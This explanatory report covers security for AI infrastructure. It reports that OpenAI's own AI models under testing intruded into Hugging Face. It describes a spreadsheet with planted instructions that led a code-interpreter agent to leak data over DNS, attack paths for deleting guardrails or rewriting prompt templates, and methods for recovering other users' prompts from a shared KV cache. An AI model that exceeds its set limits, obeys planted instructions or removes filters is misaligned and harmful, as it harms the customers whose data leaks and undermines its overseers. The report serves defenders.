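Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. No single alert revealed the intruder, but the system flagged the compromise because several signals fitted together. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

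Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

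Hugging Face closed the paths that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what software may start in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The change to the alerts suggests that the response that weekend was too slow, though the company doesn't say so.

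On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own AI models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the individual techniques were ordinary and that, once the models could run code, the attack relied mainly on stolen service credentials. On that view, the weaknesses that Hugging Face repaired would have been just as useful to a human intruder.

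### Why the same mistakes return

One reason the same flaw appears in several projects is that developers copy code from each other. Lumelsky found that ShadowMQ had spread this way. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both projects. Some companies had inherited the flaw along with code they wanted for its speed.

Fixing the original code doesn't fix the copies, so someone has to know that each copy exists and repair it separately. In November 2025, SGLang had only partly fixed the flaw, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve hadn't fixed it at all. A copy may also lack its own CVE number, in which case a scanner that looks for known flaws by product name and version won't detect the flaw. Anyone who builds on another project's code is exposed both to accidental flaws like these and to malicious code like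 that which attackers planted in the gateway software LiteLLM.

Lumelsky doesn't think the developers were careless. Projects compete on performance and move quickly, the documentation rarely warns about the dangerous function, and AI coding assistants repeat common examples. Sysdig adds that companies often install model-serving software without their usual security review. Oligo, like Sysdig, sells products that monitor such software, but anyone can compare the matching files.

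The other reason is that developers designed much of this software for trusted networks. Ray's Jobs API, the ZeroMQ messages and LMDeploy's administrative commands make sense on a private cluster where every user is a colleague, because a login there adds work and seems to add little protection.

But the assumption that the network keeps strangers out fails as soon as someone connects the cluster to the internet, which may take only one wrong setting. It can also fail while the cluster stays private. The LMDeploy attacker never had access to the internal network but could make the server send requests there. One program with a request-forgery flaw can therefore expose other programs on the same network that rely on it for protection.

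Anyscale's argument has some merit, because Ray exists to run the code people submit, and no patch could enable it to recognise hostile code. But Ray could check who is submitting the code, and the exposed servers suggest that many users missed or ignored the warning about trusted networks.

The public catalogues haven't settled the matter. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marks the original flaw as disputed. Ray version 2.52.0 added token-based login but left it off by default, and a security company registered that default as a new flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* records that the catalogue's administrators withdrew the entry in December 2025, partly because the default wasn't a vulnerability under the vendor's own security model.

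When Anyscale introduced the login, it promised to make it the default later. In August 2026, after attackers had exploited another flaw in Ray, Anyscale was still working towards that, and users had to turn the login on themselves.

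## Separation between customers on shared hardware

Cloud companies often run several customers' work on the same machines. Each customer therefore needs protection from the others, who are already inside the network and may be as hostile as any outsider.

### What each layer separates

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtualisation layer, or hypervisor, normally stops a program in one virtual machine from reading another's memory. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the system, but all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container, whereas a customer in a virtual machine would also have to defeat the hypervisor.

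A cloud company can give each tenant a whole accelerator or share one among several. Nvidia's chips support three ways of sharing. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the hardware into up to seven parts, each with its own processing units and memory. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on the chip at once, and a crash in one can bring down the others. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip, and nothing stops one of them from filling the memory. Only MIG makes sense for tenants who don't trust each other.

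Customers who send prompts to a hosted model also share an inference server, which often processes their requests in the same batch. The hypervisor and the kernel treat that server as one program, so only the server's own code keeps their requests separate.

| Layer | What each tenant has separately | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Operating system and memory | Hypervisor and physical machine |
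| Container | Files and a private view of the system | The host's kernel |
| MIG | Processing units and accelerator memory | The chip's driver and its link to the host |
| MPS | Memory addresses | Processing units, and the effects of some crashes |
| Time-slicing | Turns on the chip | The chip's whole memory capacity |
| Shared inference server | API key and account | Model, batch and sometimes the KV cache |

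### A container escape

A container can't use a GPU until software on the host connects the two. On machines with Nvidia chips, this software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. As a container starts, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks, which have full privileges on the host.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a malicious container could take over one of these hooks. The hook inherited the container's environment variables, which are settings that affect how a program runs. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra code library. The hook also started in a directory that belonged to the container, so an attacker could supply both the variable and the library. The hook would then run the attacker's code with control of the whole host.

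CVE-2025-23266 has a severity score of 9.0 and could expose the data and models of every customer on a shared host. Keeping the host off the public internet doesn't help, because customers of some AI services upload their own containers as part of normal use.

Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. CISA made the assessment on 18 July, a day after Wiz published the method, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

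Wiz calls the flaw a risk to the entire AI industry. Its researchers demonstrated the escape on a vulnerable host but didn't report using it against a cloud company's customers. They had used similar flaws to reach sensitive customer data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean, and had found another escape in the same toolkit a year earlier. Wiz recommends never relying on containers alone to separate customers, and adding a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container reaches only that customer's virtual machine.

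### Prompts that leak through a shared cache

Many inference servers keep a request's KV cache after the request ends, in case a later prompt begins with the same text. The server can then skip that part of prefill. To find matching text, it cuts each prompt into blocks of tokens and labels them with a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the scheme as:

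*h*₀ = *H*(block 0), and *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*)

Each cached block's label depends on all the text before it, so two prompts match up to the first block that differs. The label does not include the customer's identity. If a customer sends a prompt that starts with the same text as another customer's recent prompt, the answer begins sooner, and the sender can infer that someone recently sent that text.

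*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers prompts one token at a time, using the order of replies instead of their timing. The attack targets SGLang, an inference server that serves requests with the longest cached match first.

An attacker who already knows that a prompt begins "Imagine you are" can use a language model on their own computer to generate likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the". The attacker sends these guesses between two groups of identical filler requests, which end in a token that is almost certainly wrong. The first fillers to run put their own text in the cache, so the remaining fillers match it completely. A correct guess also matches completely, because the victim's text is in the cache, so it keeps its place between the two groups. Wrong guesses match one token less, so their responses come back last.

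On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack fully or partly recovered 95% of prompts, averaged over three datasets, without any background knowledge. Full recovery varied much more, succeeding for 899 of 1,000 simple instructions but only 56 of 180 prompt-marketplace templates, which contained typos, emojis and odd formatting. An attacker who knows the template has less to guess. For one fitness prompt, such an attacker needed 60 guesses to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height.

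The count of 60 guesses leaves out the filler requests. The server could run 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more than 16 fillers on each side of the guesses. If the attacker sent one guess at a time, as in this test, 60 guesses would take over 2,000 requests in total. A provider that monitors each customer's traffic is therefore more likely to notice the attack than if it took only 60 requests.

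Wu and colleagues ran the attack on a single GPU in their own laboratory. With more than 200 simulated users, other prompts increasingly often pushed the victim's prompt out of memory before the attacker could finish. A public service has many GPUs, and the attacker's requests may go to one that never processed the victim's prompt. Wu and colleagues left that problem for later work.

There is better evidence that real services leak this timing signal. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) compared response times at 17 providers. It detected caching at eight and caches shared among all customers at seven. The APIs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said. The audit tested for known prompts and didn't reconstruct other customers' text. Providers may have changed their systems since.

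The simplest defence is to add a secret value for each account, known as a salt, to the hash. Identical prompts from different accounts then get different labels, so the server has to repeat work it could have shared. *CachePrune* (2026) finds that turning off sharing between users removes most of the cache's efficiency gain.

Some researchers want to share cached computations between customers only when the text isn't private. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a system with up to 2.66 times the throughput of stricter designs. The system protects only the private text it recognises, and it may miss an unreleased product's name that looks like any other word.

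Others want to share everything and hide which requests benefited from the sharing. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines the limits of this approach. An attacker can count the server's processing steps instead of measuring seconds, so queueing delays don't obscure the result. This attack works only if no other tenant's request arrives at nearly the same time as the attacker's.

Separation by account also fails when several customers use one account. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines API relays, which forward many customers' prompts to a model provider. If a relay uses one key for all of them, the provider can't tell the customers apart, so they share a cache. Agents make cache matches easier to find because their prompts often begin with the same long public instructions. For the same reason that relay customers share a cache, a thief with a stolen API key may share one with the key's owner.

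### A sandbox that let data out

Some agents write and run their own code, for example to calculate statistics from a spreadsheet. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs such code in small virtual machines. AWS advertised the service's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a company that sells access-management software, found that code in the sandbox could still use DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

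A DNS lookup can carry data because it reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. Code in the sandbox can look up a name under the attacker's domain that begins with a piece of a stolen file. The attacker's server reads the piece and replies with a network address that encodes the next command. BeyondTrust researchers built a two-way connection this way and used it to copy test files with customer data and keys out of AWS storage.

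An attacker first has to get code into the sandbox. The researchers used a spreadsheet containing instructions that a model could follow when writing its code. The permissions the customer has given the interpreter then determine what the attacker can steal. A default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all of the account's files in the S3 storage service and had full access to the account's stored secrets.

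The virtual machine still kept tenants apart. The flaw exposed a customer's data to an outsider, and stronger separation between virtual machines wouldn't have prevented that.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix two months later but withdrew it, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. It gave the researcher a $100 gift card. AWS said publicly that its services were working as expected, that the sandbox needed DNS to reach storage, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use a private network.

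BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the technique on 15 April. Earlier press reports, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, describe the service before this fix.

### How confidential computing works

A hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A tenant therefore has to trust the cloud company's administrators and hope that no intruder takes over the host. Confidential computing uses the hardware to stop the host's software from reading the tenant's memory.

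Intel processors with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD processors with SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also start in a confidential mode, in which they encrypt traffic to and from the processor and other GPUs.

The hardware then has to prove which software is running, a step called attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces its own report. The customer can check both remotely and compare the software with the version they expected.

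*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation succeeds. A model's owner can protect the weights the same way, by sending them encrypted and giving the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. An administrator who altered the software would then be unable to decrypt the weights, because the machine would fail attestation and not receive the key.

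### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slowed models on a host with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. With well-configured software, speed fell by under 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. With standard software, it fell by 30% to 40% in some configurations. Training speed on eight GPUs fell by 10% to 13%.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. The processor must send an instruction to start each small piece of work, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per decoding step, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a unit, the slowdown was only 4%.

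Older accelerators lose more performance in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. In confidential mode, time to first token rose by 22% for a seven-billion-parameter model and 28% for a 30-billion-parameter one, while total output fell by about 15% and 17%. The paper gives the output losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as a percentage of the lower, confidential speed rather than normal speed.

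The two studies used different chips, models and software, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reporting small losses, though they also published the bad results. A customer who turns on confidential mode without tuning the software should probably plan for the larger losses.

### Physical attacks and the makers' reply

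Encrypted data still has to travel between the processor and the memory modules. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they first published in 2025. They put a small device between a memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

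The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values whose contents are known and recognise them when they reappear. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date.

With that key, they could sign a report claiming that an unprotected machine was protected. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran a language-model application without any protection. A customer who relied on the forged proof would hand over the keys voluntarily.

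*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. An ordinary tenant can't both do this and open the server, but someone who runs the data centre may be able to. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers who developed Battering RAM, a related attack on older memory, named rogue cloud employees, technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers. They also warned that someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

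Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption on current processors.

The makers' position is consistent, since they designed the server technology for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the machines. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use it to avoid having to trust the operator. Some of these applications now check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre. This helps, but it means trusting the cloud company again.

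Some attacks need only software on the host. AMD released a fix for one, described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected virtual machine. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that traces which parts of memory a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX uses. AMD considers the tool's techniques already known and outside its own threat model, so that model excludes more than attacks requiring physical access.

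Confidential computing is therefore most useful to a customer or model owner who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings but not every administrator or program on the host. It also limits what another tenant can read after escaping a container and taking over the host. It gives much less protection to someone who rents an accelerator from a stranger, because the stranger can open the machine. It does not protect customers who share an inference server from each other, because their prompts are inside the same encrypted machine and may share a cache.

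## Standard defences against intrusion

Hardware encryption helps against a hostile host, but most of the intruders described so far had a working key or found a server that required no login or had an unpatched flaw. The usual defences against such intruders are older than language models, and most work the same way on any cloud system.

### Keeping an intruder out

A program that runs in the cloud usually does not need a stored key. The platform gives the machine or container a signed statement of its identity, which the program presents to the cloud's credential service when it needs to call a model. The service checks the signature and returns a credential that expires, often after about an hour, and the program fetches a new one before then. The source code contains no key to leak, and a credential copied into an old file has usually expired by the time anyone finds it. This helps much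 less against attackers who can already run code on the machine, since they can request fresh credentials too.

Many programs still need stored keys, particularly if they run outside the cloud platform they call. Secret scanners search source code for keys, preferably before a programmer publishes it. They work best on keys with a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix, and may miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. The owner of a published key has to revoke it, because deleting it from the code still leaves it in older versions and other people's copies.

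A customer can also restrict where calls to a model come from. Cloud platforms offer private network paths, which connect an application to a model's API without crossing the public internet. If the customer rejects calls that arrive any other way, a thief can't use a stolen key from an outside computer. This suits a company's internal systems but not a service that sells answers to the public. An attacker can still get requests into the private network through a request-forgery flaw like LMDeploy's.

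Owners also have to fix software flaws before attackers use them. The first attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy came within 13 hours of the main advisory, but attackers also succeed with old flaws. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives examples. The SamSam ransomware attacks of 2015 to 2018 used flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly earned the criminals $5.9 million. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released. The report also cites automated scans that found known security issues on about 40% of websites.

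Customers should also check what they install. A publisher can sign software or a model file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file comes from that publisher and hasn't changed since. But a malicious model signed by its own author also passes this check, so customers still need a file format that can't carry code. Some companies wait a few days before installing any new release, in case someone has slipped malicious code into it, but this also delays security fixes.

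### What one permission too many allows

Least privilege limits the damage once an attacker has a credential. A cloud permission names an action and the resources it applies to. For instance, if a customer-service assistant only needs to send prompts to one model, its policy can allow only that. Programmers often grant whole groups of permissions instead, because it's quicker than working out which ones a program will use.

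The security company XM Cyber studied what attackers could do with particular permissions on Bedrock. Its researcher Eli Shparaga described eight attack paths in The Hacker News (2026).

| Target | What the credential permits | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of model calls | Reading or deleting logs, or changing the logging settings | Collect other people's prompts, or remove evidence |
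| Sources of a knowledge base (company documents that a model can search) | Reading the storage, or retrieving and decrypting stored secrets | Copy documents without using the model, or log in to connected services |
| Database behind a knowledge base | Reading its settings and credentials | Take over the searchable copy of the documents |
| Agent | Creating or editing agents | Rewrite its standing instructions, or attach a malicious tool |
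| Functions that an agent calls | Editing their code or publishing code libraries | Run malicious code when the agent uses a tool |
| Flow (a fixed sequence of steps) | Editing flows | Copy data elsewhere, or remove an authorisation check |
| Guardrails (Bedrock's content filters) | Editing or deleting filters | Weaken or remove the filters |
| Shared prompt templates | Editing templates | Insert instructions into every application that uses them |

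None of these paths requires a bug in Bedrock. For example, companies keep prompt templates in one place so staff can improve the wording without releasing a new version of the application. An attacker who edits a template changes every application that uses it, and monitoring that looks for new releases will miss the change.

The damage may also extend beyond the cloud. A knowledge base often draws on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and Bedrock needs a credential to read it. Shparaga warns that an attacker who steals this credential could move into Active Directory, which many companies use to manage staff accounts.

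XM Cyber says it validated all eight paths, but Shparaga's article, which the company contributed, doesn't report any victims. He calls the starting permissions "low-level", which understates some of them, because someone who can rewrite agents and delete content filters is already close to being an administrator of the AI system.

Some attack paths also need more than one permission. Shparaga says an attacker who can change the logging settings may send the logs to storage they control. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock delivers these logs only to storage in the same account and region. The attacker would therefore also need access to storage in the victim's account.

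A customer can restrict an application's credential to little more than sending prompts, so that someone who steals it cannot use most of these paths. Staff who edit agents, filters and logging settings can use a separate role with a stronger login.

### Outgoing traffic and encryption

An inference server answers requests but rarely needs to start a connection to the internet, so its owner can block outgoing traffic except to a list of approved addresses. This makes it harder for an intruder to send out stolen data or fetch malicious software. The list has to be narrow, because the ShadowRay attackers got their instructions from GitLab and then GitHub, which many companies would approve for ordinary programming. The rules also have to cover DNS lookups, which BeyondTrust's researchers used to get data out of AWS's sandbox.

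Limiting the volume of outgoing traffic can protect model weights because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief who can send out a gigabyte a second needs about 33 minutes to copy them. At a megabyte a second, the theft takes about 23 days, which gives defenders far more time to notice.

The limit can't be lower than the service's normal traffic, though. If 10,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes a token, the text alone takes up 2 megabytes a second. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal use, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely hamper legitimate work.

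Encryption protects stored data from someone who steals a disk, and data in transit from someone who taps the network. It does little against an intruder who has a valid credential, because the cloud service decrypts the data for any caller with the right permissions. Encryption can still add a barrier if reading a file and using its decryption key require separate permissions, and few roles have both.

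### Logs of model calls and permission changes

An owner needs Bedrock's content log as well as CloudTrail to see what an intruder asked and which company data the answers contained. AWS says this log is off by default, although Shparaga writes that Bedrock logs every model interaction.

Each record in the content log includes the time, the model, the identity that made the call, the number of tokens, the prompt, and the answer. Defenders can add up the tokens for each identity to see which credential ran up a bill, and then revoke it.

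Even when the log is on, it misses some calls. AWS offers the same OpenAI-compatible APIs at more than one web address, and the log captures calls through only one of them. AWS also sets up logging region by region, so a company that logs only its usual region won't record the prompts of a thief who uses another. The attacker in CrowdStrike's case sent requests to several regions.

Some thieves avoid keys with content logging turned on, and others delete the logging settings. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* raises an alarm when anyone deletes or replaces these settings, because doing so can disable every other alarm that depends on the content of model calls. Administrators sometimes make the same change for good reasons, so someone has to check each alarm.

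An intruder who becomes an administrator of an AWS account may be able to delete the logs AWS stores there. The owner can copy the logs to a separate account that the first account's administrators can't access. The logs contain users' prompts, so few people should be able to read the copies.

### Controls that would have stopped the eight-minute intrusion

The attackers in the eight-minute intrusion started with credentials left in public storage. Short-lived credentials would probably have kept them out. Even a one-hour expiry would probably have been short enough, because files left in public storage are usually much older than that, but it would not have helped if the attackers had found the credentials fresh. A secret scanner could also have found the credentials first if it had searched cloud storage as well as source code.

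A rule that accepted calls only from the company's own network would probably have refused the attackers even with working credentials.

Least privilege would have blocked the attackers' route to administrator rights if the company had removed either the compromised user's permission to edit functions or the function's administrator role. The attackers could still have read settings across much of the account and used the other three roles they had assumed.

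Content logging would have recorded the attackers' prompts but not stopped the attackers. To stop them in time, an alarm would have had to trigger an automatic response, because they had their own administrator account after 11 minutes and few companies investigate an alert that quickly. Patching and encryption would have made little difference, because the attackers gained control of the account without exploiting a software flaw and AWS treated them as authorised users.

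### RAND's five security levels

A developer with valuable weights faces more capable attackers than these. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It also proposed five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added controls |
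|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Least privilege, a second login factor, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
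| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Least privilege is a level 1 control, and RAND considers level 1 reliable against only the most trivial attackers. Level 2 consists mainly of applying basic security measures everywhere. It doesn't account for insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

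At level 3 and above, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already have inside access or know of flaws that nobody has reported. The layers of defence are therefore independent, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Some of the experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

RAND said in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into a detailed standard for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scheme to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation.

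Outsiders can't easily tell which RAND security level a developer meets. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, said developers' levels were not publicly stated and offered only an estimate. Some developers instead name the attackers they plan for. In May 2025, Anthropic said its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's scale and RAND's don't match exactly.

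RAND's levels are based on expert judgement and don't measure how much theft each control prevents. The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about defending against the strongest attackers. Some thought the level 3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also agreed more about which controls to include than about which ones matter most. Many believed that organisations had already adopted many of the lower-level controls, but RAND gives no count. The published keys and open servers that attackers keep finding suggest that adoption is far from complete.

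### Official advice and binding requirements

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, voluntary guidance for organisations that run AI models developed by others. It recommended many of the same controls, including strict access rules, prompt patching, checks on model files and logging.

More detailed American guidance is still unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes for organisations to aim for, and adapts it to particular fields in documents called profiles. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025). It planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held three working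 sessions in April and May, but in mid-November NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", so NIST has renamed projects without changing their subject.

NIST is also writing control overlays, which are closer to instructions. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts the ones that suit a particular type of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that score or classify things rather than write text. The next news item in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the change of name in October.

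The newest federal advice, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose own AI agents break the limits set for them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Its definition of these incidents covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions.

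The recommended controls are familiar ones, including least privilege, machines discarded after one use, and outgoing connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security settings. NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI systems and may update its general guidance on logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

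Contracts can make voluntary guidance binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, whose controls federal contractors have to implement under government purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A cloud company that sells to the US government may therefore have to meet requirements that are optional for competitors that don't.

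The same could happen with NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026. The draft divides responsibility for shared data centres among the operator, the tenants and the models' owners, but according to Mondaq it emphasises the operator's duties more. If the final version enters government contracts, it could require operators to secure systems that their customers can do little to check.

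## Traffic floods against AI services

An attacker who only wants to take a service offline doesn't have to get past any of these controls. A public API has to accept connections from strangers, and an attacker can send it more traffic than it can handle. The flood can fill the network connection, exhaust the equipment that handles traffic, or overload the servers that answer web requests.

### Floods that fill the connection

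If more traffic arrives than a data centre's internet link can carry, routers drop the excess, including legitimate requests. Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against DDoS attacks, estimates that 100 megabits a second can overwhelm a server or website and that 100 gigabits a second can take most unprotected data centres offline.

Attackers can multiply their own traffic by bouncing it off other people's servers. The attacker sends small requests to public servers and forges the return address, so the replies go to the victim. This is called reflection, and it works with services that reply without first checking that the sender is really at that address. The gain is called amplification:

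amplification factor = bytes in the response ÷ bytes in the request

For example, if a 60-byte request produces a 3,000-byte response, the amplification factor is 50. An attacker who can send 2 gigabits a second can then direct 100 gigabits a second at the victim. Cloudflare reports that CLDAP, a protocol for looking up users and computers on company networks, produces responses tens to hundreds of times larger than the request.

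Attackers also use botnets, networks of hacked devices that send traffic on command. The largest publicly disclosed attack came from a botnet in November 2025. It peaked at 31.4 terabits a second and lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) puts the botnet at more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions. If all of them had taken part, each would have needed to send only about 16 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

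The record was 3.47 terabits per second in November 2021 (Cloudflare, *Famous DDoS attacks*) and still only 7.3 in May 2025 (Yoachimik, 2025, *Defending the Internet*). The figure for the 31.4-terabit attack comes from Cloudflare, which blocked it. No larger attack appears in its reports on the first nine months of 2026.

Most floods are far smaller. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) found that 98% of network-layer attacks stayed under 1 gigabit a second and 96% ended within ten minutes. Attacks above 1 terabit a second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four botnets early in the year may explain the fall, but the number had first risen sharply from about 130 in the first quarter.

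### Floods that exhaust equipment

Network equipment has to examine each packet, the small unit in which data travels, so its load depends on the number of packets as well as their size. A gigabit of traffic is about 83,000 packets of 1,500 bytes or about 2 million packets of 60 bytes. An attacker can therefore overload a device with small packets without filling the connection.

Firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, and load balancers, which divide requests among servers, often have to keep a record of every open connection. In a SYN flood, the attacker starts many connections but never completes them. The receiving machine reserves memory for each half-open connection until it has none left for real users.

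In Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), the security company Netscout describes attacks that overwhelmed line cards, the parts of a router that connect it to other networks. A failed line card can cut off customers who were not targeted, so a company that runs its model in a shared data centre can go offline because of an attack on another customer.

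### Floods of ordinary-looking requests

In a web-request flood, the attacking machines complete each connection and then request a page or call an API, as a real user would. They can't forge their return addresses because they need the server's reply to complete the connection. The Hacker News reports that the botnet behind the 31.4-terabit attack reached 205 million requests a second in a campaign that began in December 2025.

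A model API normally rejects requests without a valid key before they reach an accelerator. The gateway still has to accept each connection, decrypt the request and check the key, so a large enough flood can stop it from serving paying customers. A free chatbot is more exposed because an attacker can register accounts and send prompts that the model will answer. An attacker with a working account may not need a flood, since a few prompts that require a lot of computation can tie up the accelerators.

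Few figures cover AI companies separately. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) found that web-request attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025, to about four and a half times its earlier level. That figure is the highest spike rather than an average, and the report doesn't give the starting level. The report connects the rise to public concern about AI that month but doesn't show that this concern motivated any attacker.

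### Spreading, filtering and hiding

A service can't stop a flood by filtering traffic on arrival if the flood has already filled its connection. The usual defence is to put a much larger network in front of the service. Companies such as Cloudflare announce the same internet address from many places, so each attacking machine reaches a nearby site. Cloudflare has sites in over 330 cities, with a total capacity of 500 terabits a second. If the record attack had spread evenly over those cities, each would have received about 95 gigabits a second. Real attacks are less evenly spread because botnets have more devices in some countries than in others.

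Each site then filters the traffic. Reflected replies are fairly easy to remove. A model API, for instance, has no reason to receive replies from time servers, so the filter can drop all of them. Web requests are harder to filter, but attackers reuse their machines. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that nearly 70% of the web-request attacks Cloudflare blocked came from botnets it already knew, and about 20% came from fake browsers or had other suspicious features.

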